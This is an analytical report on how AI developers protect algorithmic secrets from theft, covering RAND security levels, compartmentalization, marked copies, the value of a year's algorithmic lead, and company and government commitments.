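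Reception should check more than a visitor's badge, because the visitor may be an impostor. Before letting in a repair crew that nobody expected, reception can phone the building manager on a number it already has, much as a help desk should call back an employee who reports a lost phone. Such a call would not have protected the East Timorese cabinet, which had presumably welcomed the renovation, but an escort who stayed in the room might have.

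Clean-desk rules appear in RAND's scale at ISL3. Staff lock away notebooks and printouts and wipe the whiteboard. The main drawback is irritation, since a team may want to keep a diagram up for a week. In the American trials, desks accounted for half of everything the researcher captured but only 29 per cent of the sensitive items, while screens accounted for 53 per cent of the sensitive items. Locking computers automatically after a short time may therefore matter more than clearing desks.

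Covering windows also starts at ISL3. Film, blinds or an internal partition can stop people outside from reading a screen. Turning the desk or moving the whiteboard to another wall is often simpler and costs nothing.

RAND's security levels don't include privacy filters until ISL4, although RAND describes reading over someone's shoulder as cheap, opportunistic and hard to detect. A hobbyist who gets a temporary job could do it. General physical controls carried over from RAND's earlier study may deal with part of the problem at lower levels. Even so, a company has no reason to wait until ISL3 or ISL4 to adopt such inexpensive measures.

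### Device bans, sweeps and shielded rooms

At ISL4, staff leave phones, watches and other personal electronics outside certain research areas. This makes it much harder to photograph a screen or record a meeting, and removes phones that someone else may have hacked. People dislike being out of reach of their families, and the ban works only if guards check for devices. The company's own laptops, each with a camera and a microphone, also stay in the room.

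At the same level, RAND adds searches of people leaving secure areas. These searches could find a drive or a printout, but not a method that someone has memorised.

Companies can search rooms for listening devices with radio sensors or by hand. Radio sensors, which RAND requires at ISL4, detect bugs that transmit. A recorder that only stores sound doesn't transmit, so someone has to search for it by hand, for example behind the television. The person who planted the recorder also has to come back for it, which gives the company another chance to catch them.

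The time between searches roughly limits how much a planted device can record. If searches always find the device, one planted at a random time will record for an average of three and a half days with weekly searches and about 15 days with monthly ones. A device could record an important meeting under either schedule, so a search just before that meeting is more useful than a regular schedule. Blocking unused USB ports, an ISL3 measure for computers, would also make sense for televisions and conference equipment, which staff seldom think of as computers.

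At ISL4, RAND requires soundproof rooms for the most sensitive discussions, and devices that add noise to windows so that a microphone outside picks up nothing useful. These measures don't protect against a recorder inside the room.

A company can go further and enclose a room or a rack of equipment in a Faraday cage, a conductive shield that stops most radio signals from getting in or out. The cage can block a bug's transmissions and contain the faint emissions from screens and cables, but it also blocks phones and wireless internet. Retrofitting an office takes long enough that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to start planning well before they need the shielding.

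ISL5 calls for facilities that meet Intelligence Community Standard 705 (ICS 705). American intelligence agencies use this standard, issued in 2010, for the rooms where staff handle their most sensitive information. Such a facility needs specialised construction and official accreditation, and may need help from the government. Getting one can take years, and a company with several separate research groups might need more than one. Staff could then work on the secrets only there, so a researcher who had an idea at home could not write it down until they reached the office.

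OpenAI has adopted some of the more expensive measures. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was using fingerprint scans to control access to parts of its offices and keeping its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that OpenAI had strengthened security at its data centres and restricted who could discuss some projects in shared spaces. The newspaper relied on unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). One of them said OpenAI had become "much more rigorous" after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI said the changes were not a response to any single incident, according to Design &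 Reuse.

A fingerprint is harder to lend or copy than a badge, and it ties each entry to a named person. But fingerprint checks protect only the doors that have scanners. If the allegations in the bugging case are true, an engineer could still walk into an executive conference room without permission more than a year after the newspaper's report. The room may have had no scanner, or someone may have left the door open.

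Keeping secrets on computers that never go online protects against most of the break-ins at AI companies described so far. It also makes physical access more valuable to thieves, who then have to send a person or a device to get the data. Researchers at the security company ESET counted 17 families of malicious software that had used USB devices to reach offline computers over 15 years. A company that takes its best secrets offline should therefore spend more on physical security.

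### The dispute over expensive measures

RAND's experts disagreed about whether companies need advanced measures such as soundproofing, shielded facilities and protection against stray signals. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that these are necessary or worth their cost, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't report how many people took each side.

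The sceptics can point out that stealing from a distance is much easier. Cathedral said its agents reached Anthropic's meeting transcripts without anyone entering the building. A soundproof room doesn't protect a conversation if software transcribes it and stores the transcript where an intruder can reach it. Hackers can also attack from a country that won't extradite them, whereas someone who plants a bug may leave fingerprints or appear on camera. Alfozan was arrested nine days after OpenAI found the recorder.

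Intelligence officers have seen a different selection of cases. The operations in Moscow and Dili succeeded against governments, which are usually more careful than companies, and the Moscow device worked for years before anyone noticed. People who have spent a career on such operations probably know of many more, but they may overestimate how common such operations are, just as a network security specialist may overestimate how common hacking is.

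Specifying the attacker resolves part of the disagreement. A criminal gang at OC3 has little reason to measure a window's vibrations when it can buy a stolen login. A state at OC4 has people experienced in physical operations and will target the building if the network is too well defended. Shielding therefore adds little protection at a company whose chat and meeting transcripts are easy to access, and more at one that has already moved its secrets offline.

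The public evidence can't settle how badly states want these particular secrets, so that remains a matter of judgement. A trial in the OpenAI case might eventually help, if it shows who, if anyone, was going to receive the recordings. Thicker walls and a Faraday cage would not have kept a recorder from storing what executives said a few feet away. The case already suggests spending first on a lock for the conference room, a camera in the corridor outside and regular checks behind the television, which cost far less and would have worked equally well against a visitor.

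## How much does dividing up information limit a theft?

A compartment is a set of information that only named people can open, kept apart from the company's other information. It limits what a thief can take after the defences at the login page or the front door have failed. For example, a recorder hidden behind a television picks up only what people say in that room. If the people who meet there know only one of the company's ten secrets, the recorder can't capture the other nine, however good it is. The same limit applies to an intruder who takes over a chat account or copies a code repository.

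Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat dividing information into compartments as the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets, and their experts strongly agreed. They let each company decide where to draw the boundaries but give examples, such as separating new model designs from methods of processing training data, or current techniques from plans for future research. Techniques that work on many models, or will stay valuable for years, should have tighter boundaries.

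### One question under six sets of rules

Dr Chen, who works on the data team, asks how the efficiency of the training team's recipe depends on the data. RAND follows this question from a company with no compartments up to one at ISL5. Suppose an intruder has taken over Dr Chen's account.

If the company doesn't divide up its information, the recipe ends up in a widely shared Slack channel and on Dr Chen's laptop, and the intruder gets all of it. The company keeps no log of who opened what, so it can't work out afterwards how many copies exist.

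At ISL1, the company has multi-step login, managed messaging and central storage. Dr Chen can open the training team's repository, so the colleague doesn't need to paste anything. The intruder can open it too, and so still gets the complete recipe and can go on to read every other team's work. ISL1's controls make the account harder to steal and record what the intruder does with it, but they don't reduce what the intruder can read.

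The amount an intruder can steal falls most at ISL2, where other teams can't open the training team's repository and Dr Chen receives only a summary. The intruder gets that summary and the data team's own material. The recipe stays out of the reply only if the training team leader decides to leave it out, and a leader in a hurry might attach the whole document.

At ISL3, an intruder gets roughly as much from the account as at ISL2, but has more trouble getting anything else. The training team's compartment is codenamed ALPINE and the data team's SUMMIT, names that reveal nothing about their contents. A researcher cleared for ALPINE writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel. Monitoring software raises an alert because this is the first transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT. An intruder who used Dr Chen's name to ask one team after another for material would leave a visible pattern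 of requests.

ISL4 deals with an intruder who takes over the servers behind the account. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every SUMMIT server can't open ALPINE's files. Two people in ALPINE have to approve Dr Chen's request, and the summary carries a mark unique to its recipient. The intruder could still learn something about ALPINE from the summary, which is on SUMMIT's servers, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues slightly overstate the protection when they write that the intruder would learn nothing.

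At ISL5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. The request goes through administrators, who may know that it is going from one compartment to another but may not see the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer and a security officer reviews it. It then travels on a removable drive, and two people must be present. Nobody can work on the secrets remotely, so Dr Chen's login is useless from outside the building. Someone who got inside SUMMIT would have SUMMIT's secrets and the summary, but would need a separate operation to reach ALPINE.

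Most of the reduction in what an intruder could learn through Dr Chen's account therefore comes from one easy habit at ISL2. The three higher levels mainly stop an intruder who has the summary from also getting the recipe.

The summary has some value too, because a rival who knew how efficiency depends on the data might learn which data to buy. And if Dr Chen asks ten reasonable questions over a year, the ten answers may together describe much of the recipe. Each transfer would look legitimate, so someone would have to read the answers together to notice how much they reveal.

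RAND's choice of victim also makes the defences look stronger, because Dr Chen is not on the training team. An intruder who took over the account of someone on that team would get the recipe at ISL2 and probably at ISL3, since that person needs to read it. ISL4 offers better protection because nobody can open the most sensitive secrets alone. All of this is reasoning about how the rules should work at an imaginary company, and real staff may follow them less carefully.

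### How much smaller groups help

If each account again has an independent 1 per cent chance of compromise in a year, an intruder has about a 45 per cent chance of getting into a channel of 60 people and about a 6 per cent chance of getting into a channel of six.

Splitting 60 researchers into ten groups of six reduces what an intruder can steal through each account. It doesn't make a break-in less likely, because there are still 60 accounts to attack. The table shows the effect for a company with ten equally valuable secrets, one in each group, assuming that an intruder takes everything a stolen account can open and goes no further.

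| Who can open what | Chance of losing at least one secret in a year | Chance of losing all ten | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 researchers can open everything | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Ten compartments of six people | 45% | Practically zero | 6% |
| Ten compartments, with each researcher in three of them | 45% | Practically zero | 17% |
| Ten compartments of six, plus two administrators who can open all ten | 46% | 2% | 8% |
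| Ten compartments of six, plus a 5% yearly chance that a shared flaw opens every account | 48% | 5% | 11% |

The third row is probably closer to how a research company works than the second, because people work on several things at once. Even in that row, the average loss is well under half of what it would be with no compartments. The 1 per cent figure is only illustrative, and the real risk must differ a lot between a researcher with a hardware key and a contractor who works on a home computer.

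The weakest assumption is that compromises are independent. The 60 researchers use the same login system, chat service and model of laptop, and a flaw in any of these can expose all of them in one day. The last row includes a 5 per cent chance of such a flaw, so no reduction in group size can bring the risk to any one secret below 5 per cent. In the extreme case where every compromise came from a flaw that opened all accounts, a group of six would be as exposed as a group of 60.

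Shared suppliers cause the same problem. The thieves who stole Salesloft's tokens compromised more than 700 organisations through that one company. If all ten compartments had connected the same app, dividing up the information would have given little protection against those thieves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that, at ISL5, the most sensitive compartments use different suppliers, cloud accounts and sources of hardware.

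Splitting compartments between suppliers makes a total loss less likely but doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5 per cent chance of a breach each year. With one supplier for everything, the company has a 5 per cent chance of losing all its secrets. With two, each serving half the compartments, the chance of losing at least half roughly doubles to just under 10 per cent, while the chance of losing everything falls to 0.25 per cent. The average share lost is 5 per cent either way. Whether splitting helps the company depends on whether a rival needs all the secrets or would gain nearly as much from half.

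### Compartments at Anthropic and OpenAI

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how the company divided up information. Anthropic had found changes to model design that made training more efficient, which it called "compute multipliers" because each was equivalent to having more computing power. It told people about a particular one only if they needed to know, so very few people could leak all of them, though more could leak one. Amodei compared the approach to that of intelligence agencies and resistance cells.

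Amodei also said that a company of 1,000 people where everyone knows every secret is guaranteed to have both a leaker and a spy. Anthropic had introduced these measures only a few months before the interview, when it was far smaller. It still shares some sensitive material widely. The public version of its recent *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits passages to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections, but all full-time employees receive the complete text. That may be sensible for a document about company-wide goals, and it doesn't show that training methods circulate as freely. But an intruder with any full-time employee's account could probably read the missing passages.

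An older post, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, mentions that the company was introducing two-party controls, but it is too general to show whether they applied to research secrets. RAND requires something similar at ISL4, where two people must take part before anyone can open the most sensitive secrets.

OpenAI calls its version "information tenting". The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that an employee could learn about a project only after being "read in", or formally admitted to it. The tents separated code, data and conversations, according to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report. One tent covered o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. McKay writes that only people cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared office space, so employees had to know who could hear them before mentioning it.

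Some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. This was also a security weakness. If someone who needs one fact has to be admitted to the whole tent, the tent will include many people who need only a fraction of its information, and an intruder can use any of their accounts to get all of it.

OpenAI later refined the system. The same person said more people were being read in on the particular things they needed but not on others. This is closer to RAND's example, where Dr Chen gets an answer without joining ALPINE. It should let the company keep each group small without withholding what colleagues need to know, although someone has to decide what each person needs and keep that decision up to date. The published accounts don't give the number of tents or the number of people in each.

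*Reflections on OpenAI*, a July 2025 essay by a former OpenAI engineer about the same period, describes a very secretive company that split its Slack into "a handful" of workspaces with different permissions. Nearly all communication was on Slack (the engineer received about ten emails in more than a year), so the boundaries inside it mattered a great deal. A handful of workspaces is a coarse division for more than 3,000 people, though private channels presumably divided the workspaces further.

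### Marked copies, altered copies and alerts

A company can also set up compartments so that a theft leaves evidence. One way is to mark each copy of a document for its recipient, which RAND requires at ISL4 for critical data. A mark can be as small as a choice between two wordings. Six such choices in a document allow 64 versions, enough to give each of 60 people a different one. If a copy turns up at a competitor or on the internet, the company can tell whose it was.

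A mark identifies an account, not a thief, so if an outsider broke into Dr Chen's account, the mark would point to Dr Chen. Investigators would still know which account and which weeks to examine. None of the marks survive if the thief explains the method in new words, which is easy when the secret is short.

Altering the substance of a document avoids that problem. In what spies call a canary trap, the company gives different people slightly different versions of the facts and checks which version leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest doing this with training recipes or settings. If one compartment's copy lists a setting as 0.3 and all the others list it as 0.2, a thief who rewrites the whole recipe will probably keep the 0.3.

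An altered setting could also mislead the company's own researchers, who might waste an experiment or a large training run on it. The company can limit the damage by altering only details that hardly affect the result, but a competent rival would test and retune the settings anyway, which could erase the evidence. The company could also plant a complete false recipe that no honest employee has any reason to open.

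A more basic limit is that both methods work only if the stolen material turns up where the company can see it. A rival that uses a training method privately may never publish it, so marked and altered copies are probably better at catching leaks to journalists than quiet thefts by competitors.

OpenAI reportedly has a tool for tracing the first kind of leak. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays a report by The Information, the security team gives the tool a news article about the company's internal affairs. The tool searches internal documents, Slack messages and emails for the same information, then lists the files or channels that contain it and the people who had access. It's unclear whether this has caught anyone. Compartments would make such a search much more useful by shortening the list of people to investigate, for example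 from 3,000 to six. But a tool that can read every team's messages also weakens the compartments, because anyone who broke into it could use it to find the most valuable secrets.

Of these aids, only alerts on transfers between compartments might stop a theft while it is happening. RAND introduces them at ISL3. The software flags the first transfer from one compartment to another. It also flags repeated copying from several compartments to one place, which an intruder collecting secrets would tend to do. The number of first-time alerts should be manageable, because 20 compartments have 380 possible routes from one to another and each route can trigger that alert only once.

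At ISL4, the operating system also tags every file made from a secret one and blocks it from going anywhere unauthorised. It can track a copied file that has been renamed and edited several times, but not an idea that someone remembers and types out on another machine. An intruder who reads only what is in Dr Chen's compartment crosses no boundary, so the transfer alerts don't go off.

### How secrets get out of their compartments

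Much of what researchers know never passes through software that could block it. If two friends from different teams have lunch and one complains about a failed experiment, the other learns something from outside their own compartment, and neither has done anything that feels like a breach. RAND's measures against this are training and a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, which both depend on people recognising a secret before they mention it. OpenAI's rule about o1 was stricter, but it covered only one project.

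Friendly talk between colleagues can help an outsider because it spreads secrets to accounts that shouldn't hold them. If one of six people cleared to know a secret tells a friend at work, the friend may repeat it in a channel that 200 people can read. An intruder who takes over any of those 200 accounts will find the secret there, although the company's access lists still show only six people with access to it.

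Shared systems can expose one team's secrets to another even if staff never discuss them. The OpenAI engineer describes a "giant monorepo", a single store holding most of the code the engineer worked with. Someone with one team's login can read other teams' code in such a store unless the company restricts access to parts of it. The engineer doesn't say in the essay whether OpenAI did. Backups, search tools and databases of experiment results need the same restrictions as the original files. Fortune (2026) points out that an AI helper trained on all of an intelligence agency's secrets would also remove the barriers between the agency's compartments.

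At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would minimize the databases and services that sensitive compartments share, and have independent testers look for forgotten routes between them. Testing matters because these routes are left open unintentionally. For example, a team may set up a temporary link for a joint experiment and leave it in place afterwards.

Administrators are a weak point because they run the systems that enforce the boundaries. From ISL3, a central system controls access to each compartment, and any change to a compartment's member list takes effect automatically on every connected system. This makes it quick to remove people, but it also lets an intruder who can edit the lists add a stolen account to all ten compartments in a few minutes. RAND proposes giving administrators their powers only for short periods and splitting the most important keys among several people,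 so that no single account is enough. At ISL4, each compartment has its own keys, so even an administrator with full control of one compartment can't read another.

Some people need to know nearly everything. Amodei acknowledged that a few people at Anthropic could leak all the compute multipliers. The former OpenAI engineer writes that the best research managers connect many separate research efforts and bring them together in a larger training run. An intruder would gain more from these people's accounts than from almost any others, and dividing their teams into compartments doesn't reduce that gain. A company can at least protect those few accounts much more strictly than it could protect everyone's.

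The training run also has to combine the secrets. Ten teams can develop ten techniques separately, but the program that trains the next model may use all ten. At ISL3, RAND recommends assembling the sensitive parts only when a job starts, then removing them or restricting access when it ends. An intruder then has to be in the right system while the job runs, which isn't much of a restriction if the run lasts several months.

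People who change teams keep their knowledge and often their old permissions. If a researcher moves once a year and nobody removes the old access, an intruder who takes over the account after four years can open five compartments. Frequent reviews of access lists would fix the permissions, but these reviews are harder to keep up at a company like OpenAI, which roughly tripled its staff in the engineer's first year and could lend two experienced engineers to another team a day after the request.

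No review can remove what people remember. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make moves between top compartments rare and require a waiting period where appropriate, but they don't suggest how long it should last. Six months would be enough for a technique that rivals will soon rediscover, but not for one that will stay valuable for five years, because the researcher will still remember it. If the researcher later explains it in the new team's chat, an intruder in that chat can read it without ever getting into the old compartment.

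## How much protection is worth its cost, and who should provide it?

The strictest compartments slow down the research they protect, and the secure buildings that RAND requires at ISL5 can take years to get. A company deciding whether to accept these delays needs a rough idea of what a thief would gain from its secrets.

### What a year's lead is worth

One way to estimate this is from how quickly algorithms improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every 8.4 months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round this to eight months.

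At that rate, the cost of training an equally good model halves one and a half times a year, which means it falls by a factor of about 2.8 (2 to the power of 1.5). A model that would cost $500 million to train with last year's methods would cost about $177 million with this year's. A rival who was a year behind and stole all of this year's methods would save about $323 million on that training run. The rival could instead spend the full $500 million and get a model that would have cost $1.4 billion with the older methods.

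The range of plausible values is wide. The first and last rows of the table use the ends of Ho and colleagues' 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Time for the required computing power to halve | What a year's lead is worth | Cost of the $500 million run | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | A factor of 6.3 | $79 million | $421 million |
| 8 months | A factor of 2.8 | $177 million | $323 million |
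| 14.3 months | A factor of 1.8 | $279 million | $221 million |

More recent figures hardly change the average. In their 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, which would cut the cost of the run to $167 million. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the average hides large differences between secrets. At the scale of computing that developers used in 2023, 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) came from the move to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM. Most of the rest came from the Chinchilla finding about balancing model size against data.

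Suppose a company makes ten discoveries in a year that together are worth a factor of 2.8. If all ten are equally useful, a thief who takes one saves about $49 million on the $500 million run. If one of them provides 72 per cent of the gain, stealing it saves $264 million, and stealing any of the other nine saves only about $16 million. In the second case, the company should focus most of its effort on protecting that one secret, if it knows which one it is.

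A company may not know how much a technique is worth, because the gain can depend on the size of the training run. By one estimate in the 2025 paper, algorithms improved 22,000-fold over ten years, but the gain could be as low as 20-fold for very small runs, so a small experiment may understate a technique's benefit in a large one. Secrets like these are therefore worth most to a thief who can already afford a lot of computing power.

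AI could make secrets both more valuable and shorter-lived. If AI tools doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year, a year's lead would cut the cost of the $500 million run to $56 million. Each technique would also go out of date about twice as quickly, so lasting access would matter even more than it does now.

### Why a thief would usually gain less

These figures assume that the thief is a full year behind, takes everything the victim learned in that year and uses it as well as the victim does. Few thefts would meet all those conditions.

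If the rival would have made the same discoveries within three months, it gains only those three months from the theft. That is worth a factor of 1.3, or $114 million on the $500 million run. A thief who needs two months to understand and test the stolen methods has even less time to benefit.

Much of what makes a method work is also unwritten. An experienced team may recognise from a graph that a training run is about to fail, but the written recipe may not explain how. A thief without such a team may waste expensive runs learning this. Years of stolen chat messages would help the thief but wouldn't replace practice at training models.

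To save $323 million, a thief must still spend the remaining $177 million on a training run and have the chips, data and engineers to do it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without these could still sell the secret to someone who has them, or use it to fill one particular gap.

Finally, rivals can hire the people who know the secrets. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. A departing researcher isn't allowed to take documents or disclose trade secrets, but will find it harder to avoid using general skill and a sense of which ideas failed. The more a rival can learn by recruiting, the less it gains from a break-in. This is less true of a foreign state, which may have trouble recruiting the same people.

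However, a thief can reuse a training method until something better replaces it. Completing three $500 million runs in that time would save the thief three times as much as with a single run.

The thief's gain also differs from the company's loss. The company still has the method after the theft and loses only its advantage over the thief. If the thief is a foreign military that doesn't sell chatbots, the company may lose almost no revenue. Other people might be much worse off, but the company has no commercial reason to pay to protect them.

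### DeepSeek as evidence for both sides

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models performed about as well as leading American ones on several benchmarks. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, public reports suggest that DeepSeek used roughly a tenth as much computing power and money. If so, good algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, which is a reason to guard the algorithms closely.

The saving may be smaller than it looks. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, but that excluded earlier research and experiments, which were most of the work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total, but that isn't the full cost of V3 either, because DeepSeek can use the servers for years.

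People also disagree about where DeepSeek's methods came from. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute its success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation (training one model on the answers of another). OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. This kind of distillation uses a product's public answers, so stronger protection for workplace chat or offices would not have prevented it.

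There is no public evidence that DeepSeek used secrets stolen from inside an American company. If it caught up through its own research and by querying public models, secrecy delays a capable rival by less than the value calculation suggests. But DeepSeek might have caught up sooner if it had used stolen methods, and nobody outside the company can tell how much sooner.

### The argument over secrecy

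Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about Chinese theft, argued for much stronger security in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as a far larger supply of chips, and that AI companies protected them little better than ordinary startups would. He also argued a clear lead over China would give American developers time to make powerful AI safe. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a two-year lead would be worth as much as nine times the computing power, so his claim about chips is plausible for a thief who can use everything they steal.

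The safety argument is less certain because a lead provides time only if the leading company slows down, and competition with other American companies may prevent that.

Dean's *Security Forecast* was similarly bleak in April 2025. In the AI 2027 scenario that it accompanies, the leading American company in early 2026 has reached only about the second of RAND's five security levels and is working towards the third. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well, since small teams got into internal systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic within days. However, OpenAI had already adopted some measures from higher levels, such as keeping its most sensitive technology offline, so security at real companies seems more uneven than in the scenario. The scenario's main theft, of model weights by China, happens in February 2027, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

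Critics of strict secrecy worry that it slows research. Suppose security rules slow a company's algorithmic progress by 10 per cent for a year. By the end of that year, the company would need about 11 per cent more computing power to reach the same result, which would add $55 million to a $500 million run. If losing the year's secrets would cost the company $323 million, the rules would be worth it only if they cut the annual chance of that loss by at least 17 percentage points. Few companies could show such a reduction, and many would lose less than the thief gains. But a rule against pasting recipes into chat slows research by far less than 10 per cent.

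Secrecy also harms science. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and other companies, including OpenAI, built their language models on it. The field would probably have moved more slowly if Google had kept the design to itself. Society therefore has a reason to favor publishing, though that reason may not persuade a company whose competitors benefited.

Secrecy may also prevent outsiders from checking whether a company's models are safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) tries to address this. It allows the company to remove technical details of its models, training methods and other trade secrets from its public risk reports. If the removed passages matter to the overall assessment and the report covers a highly capable model, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish comments, including on whether the omissions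 were justified. However, the reviewer's organisation then also holds the sensitive text, and it may be easier to break into than Anthropic.

RAND takes no position on which secrets companies should protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it an open question whether the spread of broad improvements in AI is good or bad for society, and note that the answer may change as models become more capable. They suggest paying particular attention to methods for improving a finished model, which are often cheap enough for a small group to apply to a model it has downloaded. Such a method might help someone do serious harm even if it saved no money on training, and that harm would not be counted in the calculation in dollars.

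The cheaper protections are worth having no matter who is right. A phishing-resistant login, for example, costs little and is worth having even if a year's secrets are worth a tenth of the estimate. The disagreement matters mainly for measures that change how researchers work every day, including the costly physical ones on which RAND's experts disagreed.

### What companies can do alone

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, most developers could put ISL1 and ISL2 in place quickly and with little disruption. ISL3 is harder because it adds formal classification of information, a programme against insider threats and checks on suppliers, but they think a company could start on it today and still operate much like other companies. They also accept that a company may reasonably choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its algorithmic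 secrets.

At ISL4 and ISL5, companies may need a government's help to vet staff and learn of threats, as well as to accredit secure rooms. Companies can check a candidate's references and criminal record, but they can't search intelligence files for links to a foreign spy agency. Intelligence agencies may also know which companies a foreign state is targeting, and can warn them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might one day need these levels to plan early for staff vetting and verified supply chains, as well as shielding. Planning commits a company to much less than full adoption. It might choose a new office that it could shield later, without moving any researchers into a sealed room now.

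Government vetting would be especially disruptive at AI companies. The United States normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens, and many AI researchers come from other countries. A company that required clearances for access to its most valuable secrets would have to exclude some of the people who discovered them. Vetting also creates files that are useful to spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people.

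There is still a good argument for shared standards. Suppose three companies have independently discovered the same technique, and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing it to a particular state in a year. The state has a 27 per cent chance of getting it from at least one of them. If one company spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, the state's chance falls only to 20 per cent. The careful company has paid the full cost, but its rivals' weak security has removed most of the public benefit. If all three cut their risk to 1 per cent, the state's chance falls to about 3 per cent.

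A government could require a minimum standard of security or pay part of the cost. Public spending would be easier to justify for measures needed only against hostile states, since companies already have a commercial reason to keep out criminals and competitors. Public money would probably bring government oversight, and some companies may not want officials to know what they are working on.

### What companies have promised

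In October 2024, Anthropic published security plans, which it called non-binding, that explicitly cover algorithmic secrets. It said it would restrict access to training techniques and settings through clearance levels and role-based permissions. It also planned to monitor access to valuable intellectual property, plant decoys such as fake model weights, and regularly search its premises for listening devices and intruders.

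Anthropic's formal standard, as described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), focused on model weights. Version 3.1 of the company's policy, which took effect in April 2026, has the same focus. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's fourth level for AI that can automate or greatly speed up research in fields such as AI itself, but the only theft it warns about is that of weights. It mentions training methods only as information that Anthropic may leave out of its published reports.

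Some measures in that policy would protect secrets anyway. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats. It has also started several ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. But it also promises to give complete risk reports to staff with ordinary clearance, which exposes secrets in the same way as the company's widely shared roadmap. Anthropic has since revised the policy again, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

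The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also defines its security levels by how well they prevent theft of model weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tied security requirements to the dangers of particular models. This approach doesn't suit training techniques well, because a technique may not belong to any single model and may exist long before anyone uses it to train a dangerous one.

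Focusing on weights is sensible because these frameworks mainly address catastrophic misuse, and a criminal can run a stolen model without building anything. A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with a lot of chips. This reasoning is weaker when the concern is a hostile state that has the chips, or research that suddenly speeds up everywhere.

Companies can protect secrets without publicly promising to. OpenAI uses information tents and Anthropic limits who knows about its compute multipliers, both for commercial reasons. But outsiders can't tell how well such measures work, and a company can drop them without telling anyone.

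### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a two-page agreement with President Trump. Under the agreement, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor to check the controls again, and have a board committee oversee all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

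None of the agreement's four parts, as Mascellino describes them, requires companies to protect weights or algorithmic secrets from theft. The agreement says companies should make sure their own models don't hack into other systems, which might prevent some break-ins elsewhere but doesn't keep outsiders away from a company's research. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

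Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same date. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

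A company could choose to cover theft of secrets in its standards, and an auditor could then test whether it meets them. But auditors may need access to sensitive systems and documents, and the company would then have to protect another group of outside accounts and laptops.

### Who has to be told about a theft

No general American rule requires a company to announce that someone has stolen a training method. CISA can collect reports of cyber incidents, but in November 2026 only federal civilian agencies had to submit them (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Others can report voluntarily.

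That may change for some companies. A rule under review at the White House since 1 October would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing the rule, and many comments on the draft asked for a narrower scope. It isn't clear whether AI developers would count as critical infrastructure.

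Listed companies have a separate duty to investors. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 gives them four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so a large theft there could fall under the rule. But the company has to notice the theft and then judge its importance, which is difficult when the stolen method still works and sales haven't fallen. The rule also covers cyber incidents, so it is poorly suited to secrets taken by photographing a whiteboard or talking over dinner.

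California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights and to report certain safety incidents to the state. Theft of weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury, and the law has no equivalent category for algorithmic secrets. So a breach like OpenAI's in 2023, which the company kept from the public, might still go unannounced.

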